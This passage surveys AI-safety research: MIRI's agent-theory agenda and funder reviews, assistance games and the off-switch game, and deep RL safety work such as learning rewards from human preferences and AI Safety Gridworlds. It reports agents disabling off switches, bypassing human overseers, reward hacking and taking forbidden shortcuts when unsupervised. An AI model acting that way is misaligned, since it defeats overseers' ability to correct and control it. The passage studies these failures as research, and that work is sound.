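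Taylor described MIRI's concern about the first AI systems powerful enough to decide the world's future. These systems would be good at planning, but on the usual path of development, the planning would take place in subsystems and not at the top level. This planning would probably come with more or less arbitrary goals, and a very powerful system with such goals would cause a catastrophe. MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning that developers could build into the top level, where they could understand and direct it.

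Owen Cotton-Barratt was most doubtful about the first step, because a system might plan very well within a limited area, as AlphaGo does on a Go board, without a wider view of the world. Taylor also conceded that MIRI's focus on problems such as decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. Soares clarified that he did not think developers had to understand good reasoning to build powerful AI, and that he would have been less worried if that were necessary. He thought that developers who understood it would be better able to keep the important reasoning in "transparent boxes".

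In Taylor's version of the argument, formal agent theory is a different kind of hedge, and its value depends on how the theory is used. If it works like probability theory, it can help researchers analyse whatever kind of AI is built, but if its purpose is to put good reasoning at the top level of a system, it helps only when developers build AI that way. A company that already had a powerful neural network might see no reason to start again with a more transparent design.

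A 2022 review by Issa Rice and David Manheim grouped the arguments for formal agent theory into four types: incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. The precise specification argument depends on developers building a system to match the theory. The prediction argument requires only that the theory describe how advanced systems behave, however they are built, so it gives a better reason to expect the research to apply across different kinds of AI.

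### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research before making its first grant to MIRI. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to get a sense of what an additional researcher might achieve. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the other was about systems that reason about computations like their own.

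Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers, and two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Separately, Daniel Dewey, who ran its grant-making on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Everyone on Open Philanthropy's side then met for a day to discuss it.

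Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that checks proofs about its own reasoning. The paper's outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years.

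The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its view that the agenda had low potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable if it were done well.

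The outside reviewers were asked to help judge progress, so the conclusion about deep learning rests on the views of the four advisers, who all co-wrote the rival *Concrete Problems* agenda. They were well qualified, but because they had chosen to work on existing learning systems, they were likely to doubt the value of abstract theory. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest and had worked with MIRI, tended to be the most optimistic of the four.

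The review also did not cover MIRI's strongest result, logical induction, which was the fifth item but was still confidential and not yet written up. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it, and no outside reviewer saw it.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) called the reports a "very valuable record" of how experts responded to MIRI's papers. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the work, but MIRI also had no quick way to show outsiders that its research was going well.

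How much the advisers' conclusion matters depends on how much weight a funder gives to early arrival. On Karnofsky's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, most of the probability lay outside the period the advisers had in mind. With Christiano's tenfold weight for early arrival, the early cases make up 53 per cent of the total weight, and a theory that fails in most of them looks much less attractive.

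### Dewey's estimates

In July 2017 Dewey published his estimates of how likely formal agent theory was to help. He put the chance that it would apply to early advanced AI systems at about 25 per cent. He estimated that, if there were little other alignment research, a mature theory would have a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after taking other research into account, and considered the lower figure the one that mattered for decisions.

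Dewey had found no case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design a real AI system or fix its problems. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this benefit was much weaker than the one MIRI expected. Practical systems would also have to approximate the theory, and the approximations might lose the properties that made it attractive.

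Another reason for doubt was that few AI researchers supported the work. Dewey did not think poor communication could fully explain this, because the reviewers had described MIRI's papers accurately. But he admitted that popularity was an imperfect guide. He believed MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up.

Dewey lowered his estimate from 20 to 10 per cent because of a rival approach, in which AI systems learn to reason from human examples and feedback. He put the chance that other research was more promising at about 75 per cent. Multiplying 20 per cent by the remaining 25 per cent would give 5 per cent. His higher figure of 10 per cent makes sense if learning from people is more likely to fall short in the cases where theory is useful.

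Much of Dewey's 25 per cent came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look like the systems of 2017. On the central estimates for the end of 2017, single deep-learning systems and collections of services together had a 55 per cent chance of being the first general AI. If the theory had only a 5 per cent chance of applying to either, it would need about a 49 per cent chance of applying to the other paradigms to reach 25 per cent overall. Somebody could therefore agree with the advisers about deep learning and still regard the theory as a good hedge in case general AI came from another paradigm.

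Dewey concluded that MIRI was about the right size. He wanted enough of this research to continue that people could find out whether it was more important than it seemed.

### Replies and a favourable review

Soares thought Dewey had summarised the case for the research fairly, but disagreed about what counted as a precedent. In his view, AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes offered better examples of useful basic theory, and that Bayesian ideas still helped people justify machine learning methods.

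Soares also denied that an AI system would have to be free of bugs or proven safe. He worried about small early choices that are hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares feared that developers who did not understand their system's reasoning would make similar mistakes and find them very difficult to correct late in a project.

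When Dewey asked which failures the theory would prevent, Soares replied that MIRI expected it to help in a general way with many kinds, including deception and unstable goals. Basic science often helps in this way, but the claim was hard to test because a funder couldn't pick one failure and check whether the relevant theorem, once proved, prevented it.

Better evidence about the quality of this research came later in 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers' combined views still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

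The two reviews are compatible, because an excellent theorem about ideal reasoning may be of no use for a trained neural network. The new review gave a funder more reason to raise its opinion of MIRI's researchers than its estimate of how much of the theory would carry over to deep learning.

### MIRI's own hedge

MIRI's second agenda, from 2016, reduced its dependence on that transfer rate. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, assumed that future systems would use algorithms broadly similar to those of the time, but would be far more capable. They proposed eight topics:

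- noticing when training examples leave a question open
- imitating people reliably on difficult tasks
- helping a human overseer judge a system's work
- pursuing goals in the outside world, not just in the system's own sensor readings
- learning concepts that leave out strange borderline cases
- achieving a goal with few side effects
- stopping once a goal has been achieved well enough
- removing incentives to deceive people or compete with them for resources

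They illustrated the first topic with a well-known parable about an army that trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to detect brightness. A safer system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under clouds and ask for clarification.

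Taylor and colleagues acknowledged a fair amount of overlap with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discusses unfamiliar inputs, the same technical challenge as in the tank example. They said they gave more attention to less explored topics. They also wanted stronger guarantees, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period of training.

This was a sensible hedge for MIRI. If deep learning led to general AI, half of its research would start from roughly the right kind of system. It added less to the field as a whole, because other groups with more machine-learning experience were already moving into the area. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI lacked hands-on machine-learning experience, with Taylor the only recent exception, and doubted that MIRI had an advantage there.

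MIRI carried out only a small part of the plan. At the time of Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, very little work on the new agenda existed. MIRI said that the resulting grant would support both agendas, but the new one depended on a few people. Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of the new agenda's four authors, left the institute in 2017, and a third, Andrew Critch, took leave to work at CHAI. By the end of the year MIRI was again mainly a centre for theory and had largely stopped hedging between the two agendas.

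### After 2017

*Embedded Agency*, published in 2018 by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, presented most of the 2014 problems as consequences of one fact, that an agent is part of its world. That year MIRI also began keeping much of its new research private. At the end of 2020 it reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders had come to believe that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the race to build more powerful AI. The institute's agent foundations team left that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international halt in a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

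The leading language models do not use logical induction to form their beliefs. Some of the decision problems have been easier to reuse than the theorems, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, so a prisoner's dilemma against a copy can now really occur. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions that test how language models reason about such situations. Tests like these can show what a model would recommend, but they don't give its developers the understanding of its inner reasoning that MIRI was looking for.

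## Assistance games

Researchers working on assistance games studied how a machine should behave when it doesn't know what its user wants. Like MIRI, they proved theorems about idealised machines, but they also wrote and tested programs, so their work fell somewhere between formal theory and machine learning.

Most of this research took place at CHAI, whose *Our Research* describes the center's aim as "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles". Ordinary AI systems maximise a stand-in for what people value, such as clicks or correct predictions, but nobody knows how to write "be good for humanity" as such a target. CHAI's alternative was a machine that starts out unsure of its goal and learns it from people.

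### A game with a hidden goal

The standard mathematical version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. It is a game between a human and a robot, which can be any artificial agent. A game consists of

⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions open to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of possible goals, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for taking actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s if the goal is θ. P₀ gives the starting probabilities of states and goals, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

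At the start of the game, a goal is chosen at random, and only the human sees it. On each turn, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The human therefore benefits from teaching the robot the goal, and the robot benefits from learning it, although neither behavior is written into the rules.

The robot begins with a probability b(θ) for each goal and updates it when the human acts:

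new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

Here πᴴ is the robot's model of how a person with goal θ would behave. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to its user wanting tea or coffee. Under πᴴ, a person who wants coffee reaches for the coffee jar 90 per cent of the time, and a person who wants tea does so 10 per cent of the time. If the user reaches for the jar, the probability that they want coffee rises to 90 per cent.

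Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and these probabilities, not the whole history. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than most games where two players have different information, though solving it can still be very hard.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a goal from behaviour, but it assumes that the person acts as if no robot were there. In CIRL, the person may do something less efficient because it teaches the robot more. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ.

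If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would conclude that staples were much more valuable and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's choice to make one of each loses 0.02 in their own output but gains 4.1 in the robot's. A person working with the robot should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while a person working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

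Teaching has risks, because the robot may misinterpret the lesson. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell described a person who uses moves in a maze as a code for their goals. A code can carry far more information than an ordinary demonstration, but if the robot decodes it wrongly, it might even minimise what the person wants. An ordinary demonstration is more robust, since it relies only on people roughly doing what they want.

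### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In 2015, MIRI researchers looked for ways to make such a machine indifferent to its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal could make a machine prefer to leave the switch working.

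The robot can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Defer to a perfectly rational human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

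Deferring to the human is best because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. A robot that treated presses of the switch as random would not have this reason to leave the switch alone.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2 when e is 0.4. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

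More generally, if the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. When p is at least 0.5, deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 90 per cent sure of its plan will defer only if the human's error rate is below 10 per cent, and one that is 99 per cent sure will defer only if it is below 1 per cent.

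In the original model, the human errs more often when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices depend strongly on the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

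Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer to a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely unsure. In simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

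The game also assumes that the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

### Treating a written goal as evidence

Most AI developers write a reward function rather than teach by demonstration. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat even a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

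"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot whose designer expects it to meet only grass and dirt. The designer rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, but the reward doesn't cover lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows its reward literally, it may drive straight in. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, where there was no lava, so the robot should consider both rewards equally likely to be what the designer wants.

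The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The probability of a written reward w̃, given the true reward w*, is proportional to

exp(β × the true value, under w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot works backward from w̃ to a range of possible true rewards. It must also plan cautiously, because a robot that simply averaged over the possibilities might treat lava as harmless.

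The cautious robot avoided lava in simulations, even when the designer had not given it a lava detector. The simulations were small grid worlds, but the method addressed harmful side effects and rewards that a system can exploit, two of the failures in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The method was closer to everyday machine learning than any other early work on assistance games.

### When the robot's model is wrong

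The case for deference depends on the robot having a reasonable model of the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when the robot lacks one. In the paper's setup, a person repeatedly gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model does better by working out what the person wants than by always obeying. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best.

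The result can reverse when the robot's model is wrong. A robot whose model left out some things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. For example, suppose the robot scores three actions on two features, as (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighting of the features makes the middle action better than both others. If the person orders it because of something the features leave out, the robot will never obey. Adding irrelevant features to the model was much safer, because the robot became more obedient and eventually learned to ignore them.

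Milli and colleagues suggested that the robot obey its first ten or so orders while checking whether its model can explain them. If the model can't, the robot should keep obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, describes a robot that may have a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a sign error makes the robot calculate +54 instead of −50. A robot with this error always takes the risky action, because it values that action at either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. Overall, the −50 outcome happens 5 per cent of the time, an average loss of 2.5, which is larger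 than the highest possible value of 2.

An off switch doesn't help here. The robot may learn from a shutdown order which case it is in, but its faulty figures make continuing look better in both. Carey noted that a wrong prior (the robot's starting probabilities) could cause the same problem. In the off-switch game, if the action has a 0.6 chance of being good but the robot puts the chance at 0.99, the robot will bypass a human who errs only 5 per cent of the time. It expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from deferring, but acting is actually worth 2 and deferring 5.5.

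Carey also tried programming the robot to obey every shutdown order. The person could then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeyed, for an average of 0.9. But this failed if the robot could avoid the places where the switch worked. Rewarding the robot for shutting down didn't work reliably either. A large reward made it shut down even when nothing was wrong, and a reward equal to what it would otherwise have received failed if it could gain even slightly by avoiding the switch.

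The check that Milli and colleagues proposed would catch some of these mistakes but not all. Carey gave the example of a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It would predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check, and then choose the bad action every time. Carey wanted a small, separately verified shutdown module that would work even if much of the rest of the system was faulty, and thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within CIRL. Carey was therefore criticizing reliance on uncertainty alone, not rejecting assistance games.

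Everitt and colleagues summarised the dispute as whether this approach to shutdown was a feature or a bug. Hadfield-Menell later told Filan that the answer depended on how well the designers had identified what mattered. If they had done it well, as they might for a driverless car, he said, the robot should weigh up each order. Otherwise it should defer, at least for a long initial period.

MIRI also objected that a robot would no longer have a reason to defer to people once it had learned everything it could from them, a problem MIRI called "fully updated deference" (discussed in Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). In the off-switch game, the error rate the robot tolerates falls to zero as p approaches 1. This is harmless if the robot has learned the right goal, but a shutdown switch matters most when it hasn't.

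### What kinds of AI it suits

The theorems are about a machine that has an explicit probability for each possible goal, a model of how people with that goal behave, and a planner that uses both. A probabilistic reasoner fits this description well. A cognitive architecture might too, if its designers could add a module for the user's goals.

The designers of a neural network trained end to end, from raw inputs to final actions, can't point to the part that represents its beliefs about the user's goal, and it may have no such part. Training changes the network until it behaves well on the examples, but many internal procedures can produce the same behaviour. One network might track what the user wants, while another might have learned habits that happened to earn reward. Designers could not assume that either would accept shutdown for the reasons in the off-switch game.

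Other parts of the research carry over better. Developers can train a network in a game that hides the goal from it, so that watching the user and asking questions earn more reward. They can treat a written reward as an imperfect description of what they want. The results about missing features also show that a system may be most confident when it has left out something important.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games were "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that using one to design a system would not meaningfully reduce the largest risks on its own. The available methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough for a system advanced enough to pose those risks. There were signs of this problem before 2018. Milli and colleagues had already noted that the full calculation could require a great deal of computing power in complex environments.

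### As a hedge between theory and machine learning

The value of assistance games as a hedge depended mostly on whether they would be partly useful for deep learning. In the central estimates for the end of 2017, the paradigms that fit the theory best, cognitive architectures and logic-based or probabilistic reasoners, had a combined probability of only 10 per cent. Deep learning in a single system and collections of services together had 55 per cent. A transfer rate of 0.2 to this second pair would add 0.11 to the research's average usefulness, slightly more than the 0.10 from complete transfer to the first pair.

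A funder had some reason to expect assistance games to be useful for general AI. AlphaGo had shown how well neural networks could work with an explicit search, and a general AI built the same way could also have had an explicit estimate of its user's goals. Assistance games were more promising than logical induction for such a system, because researchers could already run small versions and were studying how to approximate the larger calculations.

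Assistance games and formal agent theory would both lose much of their value if general AI turned out to be one large network whose reasoning nobody could inspect, so funding both was less of a hedge than it seemed. Work on assistance games would also help little with brain emulations, which would already have goals of their own. CIRL has one human and one robot, so it suited a single AI service helping its user better than it suited thousands of services affecting one another.

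Some of the research would probably have happened without money for AI safety. Roboticists were already building machines that guessed where a user wanted to move a robotic arm, and by 2014 Alan Fern and colleagues had published a model of an assistant that has to infer its user's goal. The work on shutdown and badly written rewards was less likely to happen without that money, so a dollar spent on it probably added more.

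### After 2017

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve CIRL and removed the assumption that the human is rational. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent will reliably follow shutdown requests. These include that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the human has observed.

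Assistance games remained very small until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. The assistant can't see the plan of the house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct change to a block earns one point and each incorrect change loses one.

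An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from acting in order to do the work itself.

AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network that outputs a suggested action, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each type of block at each location, and a prediction of the person's next action. During training, a search program uses these outputs to compare possible sequences of actions, and the network learns from the results. The network has an explicit belief about the goal, but it learns to form that belief instead of calculating it with Bayes' rule.

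Training also required a simulated person. Simulations that played almost perfectly were poor predictors of what real people did. The best one combined planning with imitation of five people whom the researchers had recorded. With that simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the simulated person took |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 245 |
| Trained to predict a person's building | 2% | 240 |
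| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 3% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed other incorrect ones. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant trained on people's ratings, the usual method for chatbots, because that method was hard to apply to the game.

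In an earlier test, turning off the search after training didn't make the assistant less helpful. A network can therefore learn to assist in this kind of game and then do so without explicit planning. This supports the idea that the training method transfers to deep learning, but it doesn't show that the network would accept shutdown.

Researchers have since applied related ideas to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to increase the user's ability to bring about the changes they want, without inferring a goal. On difficult coding problems, the method raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent compared with a model trained by imitation.

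*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to conversation. Each possible user goal is described in ordinary language outside the network, where developers can read it, and a second language model simulates the user. How well the method works for real users depends partly on how closely the simulated user resembles them.

Theoretical work has continued too, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds. In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63 per cent of what the best joint strategy would earn. The paper also proved that guaranteeing a higher percentage is computationally intractable.

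## Deep reinforcement-learning safety

The company safety teams mostly studied the kind of learning system their own companies were building. These systems learned from rewards, so much of the work was about what happens when a reward doesn't match what its designer wants.

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives a reward that depends on the results. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. For an Atari game, the network takes in the images on the screen and gives a probability for each possible move. It begins by playing more or less at random. A training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the network so that moves followed by more reward than usual become more likely. The aim is to make the total reward as large as possible:

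r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is slightly less than 1, so later rewards count for a little less. The reward is the only part of this procedure that describes the designer's goal. If it leaves out something the designer cares about, training gives the agent no reason to take that into account.

### Five concrete problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by their cause. A designer may specify the wrong goal, or may know the right goal but be unable to check the system against it often enough. Even with the right goal, a system may do harm while it is still learning, or because its training data was poor. They illustrated five problems with their office-cleaning robot:

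- Negative side effects: the robot shorts out an electrical socket while moving a box.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess covers the mess with something it can't see through.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
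- Distributional shift: the robot uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Reinforcement learning makes several of these problems harder, because an agent's actions affect what it sees and learns next. Autonomy adds to the danger, because a system that controls an industrial process can do damage before anyone can correct it, while a speech-recognition system's mistakes usually do little harm.

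The paper offered research proposals more than solutions, and the problem of preventing side effects shows why solutions were hard to find. A designer could penalise a robot for every change in its surroundings, but then the robot would also try to prevent changes that other people make. The designer could instead penalise only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Penalising the robot for having influence also goes wrong. A common measure of influence depends on how many outcomes an agent can choose between, so a single button that cuts off power to a million homes would hardly count. The robot might even break a vase so that it no longer had the option of breaking it later.

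Amodei and colleagues still thought a good solution could transfer between tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. This is a more modest claim than saying that a solution could transfer between paradigms.

### Learning a reward from human choices

Many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. Few people could write a formula that rewards a robot for doing a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. However, deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and having a person score all of it was impractical.

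Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reduced the cost by training a second network, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program selects pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person chooses the better clip in each pair, calls it a tie, or says that the two can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair.
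3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible.

All four steps continue throughout training, so people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour.

The reward model predicts a reward for each moment. Let R₁ and R₂ be the totals for two clips. The predicted probability that a person will prefer clip 1 is

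exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict who will win from the difference between two players' ratings. If clip 1 totals 3 and clip 2 totals 2, the model gives clip 1 a 73 per cent chance of being preferred.

The program fits the reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual choices. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1 and 1.31 if they choose clip 2, so unexpected choices change the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the predicted probability of choosing clip 1 from 73 to 71 per cent. Without this assumption, one careless answer about an obvious pair could badly distort the model.

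"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) usually trained three reward models and averaged their predictions. It then asked people to compare the pairs of video clips on which the models disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

| Task | Human choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated-robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
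| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Learned a good deal on most games, but often fell short of training on the true score |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Landed upright and repeated the flip |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned the behaviour |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

The last three tasks had no existing reward function. The backflip took less than an hour of human time. About five hours of labelling for an Atari game would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the reward model had cut the need for human feedback roughly a thousandfold. These figures were important evidence in 2017 because most machine-learning researchers Christiano had spoken to thought that training on human judgements would be too expensive.

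The evidence was limited because each result with human feedback came from a single training run, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the three new behaviours and two of the robot tasks. In the game Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the true score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it could pass any.

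Learning a reward from people was a way to reduce reward hacking, but the agent could still exploit mistakes in the reward model. In some tests, a program took the place of the people and compared clips by their true scores. When the program gave feedback only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

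Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can only state preferences. But their agent maximised its current estimate of the reward and did not assign probabilities to different possible goals. It therefore lacked the incentive to accept shutdown that uncertainty about the goal creates in the off-switch game.

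### Interruptions and small test worlds

An operator who keeps stopping an agent may accidentally train it to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than it earns by sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

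They called an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether an agent does this depends on its learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how much reward will follow each action, but they update the estimate toward different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

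Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the best next action is worth 10, but the operator forces the agent to take one worth 0. Q-learning's target is 9, as if the interruption had not happened. Sarsa's target is 0, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in environments with finitely many states, as long as the agent keeps trying every action. They also showed that a simple change to Sarsa gives it the same property.

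*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned interruptibility and seven other safety problems into small games on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. Each game has a reward the agent receives and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. The two differ for four of the problems. The other four problems test robustness, for example whether the agent can cope with a lava lake that has moved since training.

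"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) tested two recent agents: Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, and A2C, which adjusts its policy directly. Both earned high rewards but did poorly on a performance score that was hidden from them. In a boat race that paid 3 points for crossing an arrow in the right direction, they moved back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. In a game about watering tomatoes, they stood on a square that made every plant look watered. In another game, they took a forbidden short cut whenever the supervisor was absent. A2C also learned to press a button that disabled its off switch, while Rainbow left the switch working, as the theory predicted.

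The agents' failure was unsurprising because neither could see the hidden score or had any way to guess it. The games were useful mainly for testing future methods. Leike and colleagues cautioned that although such a test can reveal problems, passing it doesn't prove that a system has none.

In one game, the agent can drink whisky for 5 extra points, but it then acts at random 90 per cent of the time and struggles to reach a reward of 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because it uses Q-learning, which estimates what would happen if the agent always took its best action. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's rule learned to avoid it. Q-learning's assumption makes an agent safer when it can be interrupted, but is a weakness when the agent's own behaviour has become unreliable.

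Leike and colleagues thought research on wrongly specified goals should probably take priority over research on robustness. An agent usually earns more reward by becoming more robust, so it has an incentive to do so, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

### What the research assumed

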